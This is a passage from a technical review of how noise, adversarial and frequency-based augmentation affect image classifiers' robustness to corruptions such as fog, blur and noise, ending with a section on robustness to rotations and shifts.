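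Because Gaussian noise is in the test, Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on speckle noise, one of the four validation corruptions. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, so it is stronger in bright areas. Although speckle noise was not in the test, this network reached 46.4% accuracy over all 15 test corruptions, more than almost all earlier methods had achieved with a ResNet-50. But most of this gain also came from related noises. Based on the rounded accuracies for each corruption, the gain averaged about 27 points on the three noise types and a little over 2 on the other twelve.

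Performance depended strongly on the strength of the training noise and peaked at about σ = 0.5, above the highest level of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.38). Training on the benchmark's own five noise levels gave higher accuracy on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but lower accuracy on the non-noise corruptions. A developer who tuned σ only on noisy images would therefore have chosen the network that transferred less well.

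### Training against the worst noise

Gaussian noise is a convenient choice, but there is no reason to think it is the most useful noise to train on. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network, the generator, to produce noise that causes as many mistakes as possible. They call the method adversarial noise training. If the classifier has parameters θ and the generator has parameters φ, the objective is

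$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,E_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\,[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)]$$

The generator adjusts φ to raise the classifier's loss *L*, and the classifier adjusts θ to lower it. The overall size of the noise δ is fixed, since otherwise the generator could raise the loss just by adding more noise. In the basic version, the generator processes each pixel separately, so it can change how the noise values are distributed but cannot create patterns across pixels. Ordinary adversarial training instead computes a separate perturbation for each image.

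Half of each batch stays clean. The current generator supplies noise for 30% of the images, and saved earlier versions supply it for the remaining 20% so that the classifier doesn't forget earlier noise. A new generator, trained from scratch against the current classifier, replaces the old one three times per epoch. Without the saved versions, accuracy on the non-noise corruptions fell from 47.7% to 46.5%.

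To measure tolerance to noise, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each test image until the classifier made a mistake, then took the median size of the noise needed. They defined size as the length of the noise vector over all pixel values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, a size of 39 corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.1.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
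|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised tolerance to uniform noise exactly as much as tolerance to Gaussian noise, so transfer between noise types is possible. Adversarial noise training nearly doubled the tolerance again but added only 0.6 points on corruptions other than noise. Beyond a certain point, greater tolerance to noise seems to help little against other corruptions.

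In a second version, the generator can link neighbouring pixels within a 3 by 3 square to produce small blotches. Accuracy on snow was 39%, compared with 36% for independent pixels, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to the blotches resembling snowflakes. Average accuracy on the non-noise corruptions was no higher. AugMix, which uses no noise, reached 50.4% on these corruptions in the same comparison, so noise was not the best protection against them even in 2020.

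### Results between the two

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found transfer from Gaussian noise to salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), a year before Rusak and colleagues did. They trained Inception v3, another convolutional network, from scratch on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise with a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. When they applied the test corruptions in memory, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise and from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise. Average accuracy on the nine non-noise corruptions they could run rose by only three percentage points, from 46.4% to 49.4%.

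Most of the noise-trained network's gain on noise disappeared when it was tested on the released JPEG files. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% on images with noise added in memory and 10% on the compressed images, which look almost the same to a person. The network had learned to cope with noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression slightly disturbs that independence.

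Rusak and colleagues describe the transfer in this experiment as very weak, and they repeated the experiment with their own method on the same architecture. The table compares the average gains on the compressed images, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Experiment with Inception v3 | Gain on 3 noise types | Gain on 12 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, σ up to 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
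| Rusak and colleagues, σ = 0.4 | 19.7 | 4.9 |

The two experiments gave nearly the same results on corruptions other than noise. They differed greatly on noise that had gone through JPEG compression, where the network of Rusak and colleagues kept its advantage and the other network did not. So the better training method mainly made the network less dependent on the exact form of the noise, without greatly increasing transfer to blur, weather and the other non-noise corruptions.

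Ford and colleagues also trained on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, where the best noise level was lower. Training with σ up to 0.1 raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 81.2%, but training with σ up to 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%, largely because accuracy fell sharply on contrast and fog. The σ = 0.5 that worked for ImageNet therefore can't be recommended for every dataset.

Training on strong noise can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it fell from 75.9% without noise to 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and 72.4% at σ = 0.8. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this loss by adding noise only to a randomly placed square of the image. The rest stays clean, so the network can still learn from its fine detail. The method approaches ordinary Gaussian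 noise when the square is large, and Cutout when the noise is so strong that nothing inside the square remains recognisable.

Patch Gaussian reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error, excluding noise corruptions, from 76.3 to 73.6, while ordinary Gaussian noise reduced it only to 75.4. For the larger ResNet-200, the error fell from 68.6 to 63.4 with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Patch Gaussian also improved object detection, raising the standard score (mean average precision) from 33.2 to 34.2 on clean images and from 11.6 to 26.1 on noisy ones.

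The comparison with ordinary noise was not quite fair, however. Lopes and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most robustness to Gaussian noise while keeping the ResNet-50's clean accuracy at 76.0% or more. No network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise met that requirement, so they took the one with the highest clean accuracy, which used σ of at most 0.1, while Patch Gaussian used σ up to 1.0. Rusak and colleagues later trained a network with ordinary Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, and it scored 47.1% on the non-noise corruptions, compared with 43.7% for the published Patch Gaussian network. Their simpler method also keeps part of the data clean, by leaving half of the images unchanged rather than part of each image.

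Some other methods use the clean image as a reference for the noisy one. In stability training, the loss includes a penalty for any difference between the two outputs:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,d\big(f(x),\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here *d* measures the difference between the predicted class probabilities and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary noise training only teaches the model to label the noisy image correctly, while this penalty discourages changes in the prediction or its confidence. NoisyMix combines such a penalty with added noise and blends of training examples. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses NoisyMix as a comparison method, along with a patched-noise method that excludes from training every noise type in the test sets. This exclusion makes the test of transfer stricter than in most of the earlier work, which uses Gaussian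 noise in both training and testing.

### Why the experiments disagree

Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment used much stronger noise. This is only partly true, because the noise was moderate in absolute terms and strong only relative to the images' reduced contrast. Uniform noise between −*w* and *w* has a standard deviation of *w*/√3, or 0.20 for the test level of *w* = 0.35. According to the supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, the images were first converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% of their contrast. Relative to the remaining contrast, the noise had a strength of 0.20/0.3 = 0.67, nearly twice that of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. By a similar estimate, the salt-and-pepper test had a strength of about 0.75.

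The test was therefore much harsher, but the training noise was not consistently stronger. Geirhos and colleagues drew *w* from eight values between 0 and 0.9, and five of these give a relative strength below the 0.5 that worked best for Rusak and colleagues. A harsh test could hide some transfer. For example, training on uniform noise might give modest protection against salt-and-pepper noise that shows at 5% of pixels but not at 20%, where an unprotected network already performs at chance. This remains a conjecture, because Geirhos and colleagues report transfer between distortions at only one level of each distortion.

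The clean images in each batch are another possible reason. Geirhos and colleagues' networks that trained only on uniform noise, salt-and-pepper noise or both recognised just 8 to 11% of ordinary colour photographs, and a network that fails on clean photographs would be expected to fail on a new kind of noise too. But one of the paired networks trained on clean colour photographs and uniform noise in equal parts, the same proportion that Rusak and colleagues used, and its accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise was still below 8%. Clean images may therefore be necessary for good transfer, but they are not sufficient.

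Pretraining on clean images also probably helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer between kinds of noise. Rusak and colleagues started from pretrained networks and got worse results when they trained with noise from scratch for 120 epochs. But Ford and colleagues found strong transfer from Gaussian to impulse noise without pretraining, at least on uncompressed images. In preliminary experiments reported in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on uniform noise and saw no improvement on salt-and-pepper noise.

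*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that networks pretrained on much larger image collections and then fine-tuned are substantially more robust than networks trained from scratch. But the ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues had only ever trained on ImageNet, so its gains can't come from extra data.

The greyscale conversion and the loss of contrast can't explain the failure on salt-and-pepper noise by themselves, because Geirhos and colleagues applied both to the uniform-noise training images and the salt-and-pepper test images. They may still have contributed indirectly by making the noise stronger relative to the picture. They probably also explain much of the failure on clean colour photographs. One in eight of the uniform-noise training images had no noise, but even those were grey and low in contrast.

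The shape of the noise may also matter, because clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 changes it. With σ = 0.5, clipping turns about a third of mid-grey pixels fully black or fully white, so a network trained on this noise has in effect also trained on something like salt-and-pepper noise. Uniform noise with *w* up to 0.35 never causes clipping in the low-contrast images. But Geirhos and colleagues also trained at *w* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.9, where 17% and 44% of pixels were clipped, so clipping can't be the whole explanation either.

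The experiments show that networks can fail completely on a noise that looks familiar to people, and that training on Gaussian noise can carry over to other noises and, more weakly, to some other corruptions. They do not establish why the results differ, because Rusak and colleagues changed the type of noise, its strength, the contrast, the share of clean images and the starting network all at once. Separating the effects of these changes would require training networks that differ in only one of them at a time and testing them on salt-and-pepper noise from barely visible to severe.

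### Noise training on vision transformers

All the networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the image. Since about 2021, many image models have been vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare every patch with every other. Tests from 2026 show that noise training can help vision transformers too, but much like the older experiments, they give conflicting results on whether the benefit extends to other distortions.

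Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, on 10,000 images with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Each kind of training helped on new images with the same distortion. For example, training on strong blur raised accuracy on strongly blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. But training on one distortion made little or no difference to accuracy on the other, and accuracy on undistorted images changed little in either case.

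This is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem. The strongest training noise had σ = 0.26, about half the level that worked best for Rusak and colleagues. Their network trained with σ up to 0.38 gained only about four points on defocus blur. Gao and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. They also fine-tuned only on corrupted images. Clean accuracy still held up, unlike in the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on noise alone. The pretraining and short fine-tuning probably explain the difference.

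In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) obtained a more positive result by alternating between clean and noisy epochs. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, adding noise to every image in about one epoch out of five. Switching to noise abruptly changes the size of the updates, so they rescaled each noisy update to 0.4 times the size of the most recent clean ones. Accuracy improved on clean images, on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-C includes Gaussian and impulse noise, so part of the gain there is not transfer, but ImageNet-R contains no added noise.

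The best noise depended on the architecture. The convolutional networks gained more from impulse noise and the vision transformer gained more from Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues offer an explanation based on an expansion of the loss similar to Bishop's. Gaussian noise has a mean of zero, so on average it adds only a penalty on the curvature of the loss:

$$E[L(x+\varepsilon)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_x)$$

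The matrix *H*ₓ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and its trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Impulse noise that replaces a share *p* of the pixels with black or white does not have a mean of zero. It moves each pixel towards mid-grey on average, by *p*(½ − *x*), and this adds a term that depends on the slope of the loss:

$$p\,\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$$

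This term is largest for very dark and very bright pixels and vanishes for mid-grey ones. Wiemann and colleagues argue that impulse noise therefore discourages a network from relying on small, high-contrast details, as convolutional networks tend to do. They also argue that Gaussian noise makes a transformer less likely to pick up misleading large-scale features. Their maps of which image regions influence the output fit this account. The formulas support it less convincingly, because they assume small changes to the image, and the experiments replaced up to 65% of the pixels.

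Noise inside the network also needs tuning. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes experiments that add noise to a network's internal signals instead of to the image, including in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Noise in one of the first three layers worked better than noise in later ones. The best noise strength varied with how the test images had been modified, so a developer who doesn't know which distortion to expect can't choose one strength that is best for all of them.

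## Why does noise training help against some corruptions and hurt against others?

In the experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, noise training hardly helped with fog or low contrast, and on CIFAR-10, training with strong noise made accuracy on both corruptions much worse. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the corruptions' spatial frequency, meaning how coarse or fine their changes to the image are.

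### Images as sums of waves

Brightness changes slowly across a clear sky and rapidly across a patch of grass. Spatial frequency is the number of cycles from light to dark and back over the width of the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, the highest possible frequency is 16, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel.

The Fourier transform splits an image into striped patterns, or waves, of different frequencies and directions. In a greyscale image of *N* by *N* pixels, the wave with *i* cycles down the image and *j* cycles across it contributes

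$$a_{ij}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(im+jn)}{N}+\varphi_{ij}\right)$$

to the pixel in row *m* and column *n*. The amplitude *a* sets the strength of the stripes and the phase φ sets their position. All the waves together add up to the original image. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, and the energies at all frequencies make up the image's spectrum. The spectrum leaves out the phases, so two pictures that look nothing alike can have the same spectrum.

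Classifiers can use both coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was still above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the photographs looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% with only high frequencies, even though people could see almost nothing in the photographs. Ordinary training does not push a network to rely on the frequencies that a later corruption will leave intact.

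### Why noise favours low frequencies

Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has the same average energy at every frequency, so noise drowns out fine detail first. As a simplified example, suppose the task is to recover a clean image from a noisy copy by reweighting its frequency components. For a component with average image energy *S* and noise energy *V*, the weight that minimises the squared error is *S*/(*S* + *V*). With *V* = 1, a low-frequency component with *S* = 100 gets a weight of 0.99, and a high-frequency component with *S* = 0.1 gets 0.09.

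Yin and colleagues hypothesise that noise training makes a classifier rely more on low frequencies. This should help against corruptions that damage high frequencies and hurt against those that damage low ones.

To sort the corruptions, they took the difference between the corrupted image *C*(*X*) and the original *X*, and calculated how much of its energy lies in the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

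For CIFAR-10 images, the filter *H* keeps the highest 27 by 27 of the 32 by 32 frequencies, so noise spread evenly across all frequencies would have a high-frequency share of 27²/32², or 71%. Many blurs also have a large share because they remove fine detail, while fog and contrast changes have a small one.

For contrast, this follows from the definition. If each pixel keeps a fraction *c* of its distance from the image mean *X̄*, then

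$$C(X)-X = -(1-c)(X-\bar{X})$$

The change is a weakened negative of the image itself, and it has the same mostly low-frequency spectrum.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues tested the hypothesis with Fourier heat maps, which measure a network's sensitivity to one frequency at a time:

1. Choose one wave and scale it to length 1, where length means the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. Call it *U*ᵢⱼ.
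2. Add it to each colour channel of a test image at a fixed strength *v*, with a random sign *r* of +1 or −1, which gives *X* + *rvU*ᵢⱼ.
3. Do this for many test images and record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency and direction, and plot the error rates as a coloured map with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 images and *v* = 4, which changes a typical pixel by 4/32 = 0.125 on a scale of 0 to 1.

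The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or with adversarial training made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the very lowest. A second test used random noise confined to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

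The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C follow the same pattern. The table shows selected results in percent. Its last column is for a network that received only images with the high frequencies filtered out.

| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | Adversarial | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
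| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by six points but lowered accuracy on fog by 18 points and on contrast by 25. The average doesn't include Gaussian noise itself, because this version of the test set replaced Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur.

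The filtered network is the best evidence for the frequency account. Although it never trained on noise, it also improved on noise and blur and got worse on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes the lowest frequencies. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on contrast, but fell on noise. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but by much less on fog (90% to 88%) than on shot noise (68% to 54%).

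This explanation doesn't fit every corruption. Noise training lowered accuracy on motion blur, while the low-pass filter raised it. The noise-trained network also did much better on shot noise than the filtered one, so it must have learned something beyond ignoring fine detail.

Later researchers found a similar pattern without using noise. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), a training penalty made networks rely more on low frequencies, and they improved mainly on high-frequency corruptions. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a method that steers a ResNet-18 towards low frequencies raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 0.3 points. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% on fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% on contrast.

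### Why studies of adversarial training disagree

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst perturbation δ within a radius ε:

$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81% in the table above, but Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the larger ResNet-152. The ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on contrast.

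Much of the disagreement about adversarial training comes from the radius, the maximum change allowed to each pixel during training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier comparisons used published networks without adjusting the radius. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which was 74.5% without adversarial training, 82.7% with a radius of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual radius of 8/255.

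They also trained networks with a limit on the total length of the perturbation. The table gives accuracy in percent for several limits.

| Corruption | No adversarial training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

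As the radius increases, accuracy on noise and glass blur rises and then falls, while accuracy on fog and contrast falls from the start. The gains therefore outweigh the losses at a small radius but may not at a large one. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested had also lost general accuracy, scoring 60.5% on clean images compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

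The radius only partly explains the results. Ford and colleagues found an improvement on CIFAR-10-C with a network trained at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the network's different architecture and training settings. The size of the gain also depends on the dataset. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, even the best radius raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

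The choice of score can also change which network looks more robust. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a higher average accuracy than the ordinary network but a worse mean corruption error, 108 compared with 100. To calculate this score, they divided the network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averaged the ratios as percentages. On foggy images, the ordinary network was wrong only 10% of the time and the adversarially trained network 27%, which gave the latter a fog score of about 270. A few such high ratios outweighed large improvements on noise.

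### Keeping some of the training images clean

Noise training doesn't have to lower accuracy on fog as much as it did for Yin and colleagues, who added noise to every training image. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained this way can overfit to the strength of the noise. When all training images had noise with σ = 0.05, the loss was lowest at a test noise of just under 0.05 and higher on cleaner images. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to only half of the training images largely prevented this.

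| Training on CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| Noise in all images | 87.8 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 80.5 |
| Noise in half of the images | 90.8 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 85.0 |

The network trained on half-clean data was better on Gaussian noise and also lost less on fog and contrast, so more resistance to noise doesn't always mean less resistance to fog. Perhaps a network that sees both clean and noisy images learns to use fine detail when it is visible and to do without it when noise hides it.

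On ImageNet, the loss of accuracy on fog and contrast nearly disappeared when Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with noise in half of the images. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with noise in every image, accuracy fell from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast. Rusak and colleagues' model may also have lost less because it was already pretrained. The absolute figures aren't comparable between the two studies, because Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory and Rusak and colleagues used the compressed files.

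AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, separates clean and perturbed images more strictly. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using averages collected during training, and AdvProp keeps separate averages for the two kinds of image. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, AdvProp was 88.2% accurate on fog, almost the same as standard training. But it still lost about eight points on contrast and gained less on Gaussian noise than ordinary adversarial training did.

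### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If robustness depended only on which frequencies a corruption affects, then noise with the same spectrum as fog should be excellent training for fog. Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each wave on average, then gave each wave a random amplitude of matching typical size σᵢⱼ and added the waves together:

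$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,U_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij}\sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{ij}^2)$$

Training on this noise made accuracy on fog worse at every severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The error rate more than doubled even in the mildest fog, although the heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves. The training worked on the noise it simulated, but anyone using the heat map to predict performance in fog would have expected an improvement. This is a serious problem for the frequency account, because neither a matching spectrum nor measured robustness at the right frequencies was enough to protect against fog.

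Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because natural images have most of their energy there. Their filtering experiments support this, since accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. But the suggestion explains at most why training on fog noise didn't help against fog. It doesn't explain why the network did worse on fog than one without that training, or why it did learn to resist low-frequency noise.

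*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) offers another explanation, that random low-frequency changes destroy the normal statistics of natural images. The network would then train on pictures that no longer resemble photographs, which is consistent with the drop to 91% on barely foggy images. If this is right, keeping half of the training images clean should reduce the damage, as it does with Gaussian noise.

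A third possibility is that the spectrum doesn't capture what makes fog difficult. Fog lightens a picture and reduces its contrast, whereas fog noise darkens as often as it lightens and is added without weakening the original picture. Noise training of any kind trains a network to ignore weak variations in brightness, and in a low-contrast picture every variation is weak. The noise-trained model with two inputs did worse for a similar reason when both inputs were halved. This conjecture can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why performance on the contrast corruption improved when Yin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from ImageNet images.

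Another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that the form of the training distortion matters more than its frequency. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the corruptions they could apply during training except one, then tested each network on the missing one. Accuracy on fog was 91%, compared with 90% for standard training, and accuracy on contrast was 90%, compared with 82%. Networks can therefore learn to handle a low-frequency corruption they have not trained on, at least when the training includes similar, realistic corruptions, such as contrast changes for fog. In the same study, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations, also improved accuracy on both.

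*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that the Fourier account and other earlier ones can't explain the robustness that comes from augmentation. That claim is too strong, because the filter experiments changed only the available frequencies and still produced most of the pattern. Flat minima can't be the whole explanation either, given Geiping and colleagues' results with flips and crops.

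### Augmentation with chosen frequencies

If training on Gaussian noise protects against corruptions at only some frequencies, a natural remedy is to train on waves of every frequency. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) adds Fourier-based noise to AugMix. The heat map for AugMix alone shows better robustness only in some high- and middle-frequency regions.

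*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) uses a simpler method called Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation, or AFA. It adds one wave to each colour channel of the image, with a random frequency and direction. The wave's strength is drawn from an exponential distribution, so most waves are weak and a few are very strong. Like AdvProp, AFA uses separate normalisation for the altered images, and the training loss is the average of the losses on the two kinds of image.

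| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 73.7 |
| with AFA | 94.7 | 88.2 |
| with AFA but no separate normalisation | 92.4 | 83.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.6 | 39.2 |
| with AFA | 76.5 | 46.2 |

AFA improved the average without the usual loss of clean accuracy on these two networks, although a ResNet-18 on ImageNet lost 0.7 points. About a third of the gain on CIFAR-10-C depended on the separate normalisation, which again suggests that normalising clean and altered images together causes part of the damage.

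Whether AFA removes the trade-off is less clear. Vaish and colleagues report improvements on corruptions in general, but the largest are on noise, including single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, which closely resemble the waves AFA adds during training. Their heat maps show the most improvement at middle and high frequencies. A better average does not prove that accuracy on fog has held up, since ordinary noise training also raises the average.

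More recent work still treats noise training as a partial remedy. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* describes it as useful against high-frequency corruptions in particular. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists frequency-domain mixing as a current family of augmentation. It also reports that the share of a network's features that stay stable falls from early to deep layers under both Gaussian noise and fog. The two corruptions may therefore affect the network more similarly than their spectra suggest.

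*FastDINOv2* (2025) combines two training methods with opposite effects on robustness. The first trains the network on images with only low frequencies, then on complete images. This made the network more robust to low-frequency corruptions such as fog and contrast, but more sensitive to high-frequency ones. The second adds patches of Gaussian noise, which shifted robustness back towards high-frequency corruptions. Combining the methods can even out a network's weaknesses, although each still reduces robustness to some corruptions.

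The frequencies a network can safely rely on also depend on the task. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines tasks in which texture identifies the class but networks also pick up misleading low-frequency cues. Even the mildest fog reduced accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing low-frequency components from the images improved accuracy by up to 40%. For such a task, training on Gaussian noise could strengthen the reliance on low frequencies that makes the network fail in fog.

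## Do rotation and rescaling during training carry over to new angles, sizes and viewpoints?

How well a network recognises rotated or resized objects depends on which angles, sizes and classes its training covered. Frequency content explains little here, because a rotated photograph is nearly as clean and sharp as the original. Suppose a network trains on photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. It might then be given an object rotated by 20 degrees, which is inside the trained range, or by 60 degrees, which is outside it. It might be given a rotated object from a class whose training images were all upright. Or it might have to recognise a car from behind after training on cars seen from the front, a change that rotating a flat picture cannot imitate.

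Augmentation with rotations and shifts usually works well for a random angle inside the trained range, but often fails at the worst angle in it. Rescaling during training gives almost no protection at sizes outside the range used in training. Networks also transfer invariance poorly from classes with many examples to classes with few.

### Random and worst-case rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width and height. They first measured accuracy with one random transformation per image. They then ran a worst-case test, which tried 775 combinations (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

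They compared standard training, which already includes random crops, with training on random rotations and shifts from the same range as the test. In a third method, worst-of-10, they applied ten random transformations to each training image and trained on the version with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
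|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation almost eliminated the loss of accuracy from random rotations and shifts. But for about a third of the images that the augmented network classified correctly when unaltered, some rotation or shift within the trained range still caused an error. On ImageNet, augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Widening the training range to rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13% made little difference, and worst-case accuracy was 33.9%.

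The ImageNet network trained on random rotations was also less accurate on upright images than on rotated ones, and it lost ten points of clean accuracy. It resembles the noise-trained networks that did best at exactly the noise level they had trained on. But worst-of-10 training also used only transformed images and didn't reduce clean accuracy, so a lack of upright images can't be the whole explanation.

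Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as standard training. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy further, to 56% on ImageNet, by also taking a vote among the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies of each test image. A CIFAR-10 network trained against small pixel changes instead scored 58.3% under random rotations and shifts, slightly below the standard network.

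Accuracy also depends on how the corners left empty by rotation are filled. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images with black corners and tested them with mirrored image content there, or the other way round, accuracy dropped significantly. The angles were the same in training and testing, so the networks had partly adapted to the way the software renders rotated images.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) extends the worst-case approach with a penalty for changes in the output when the input is transformed. The paper reports that this improves both accuracy and robustness to small rotations and shifts.

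### Shifts of a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted or enlarged images by a single pixel, a change people can't see. The change was fixed in advance, whereas a worst-case test searches for a transformation that fools the network. They used 1,000 random ImageNet images to test six networks that had been trained with random crops.

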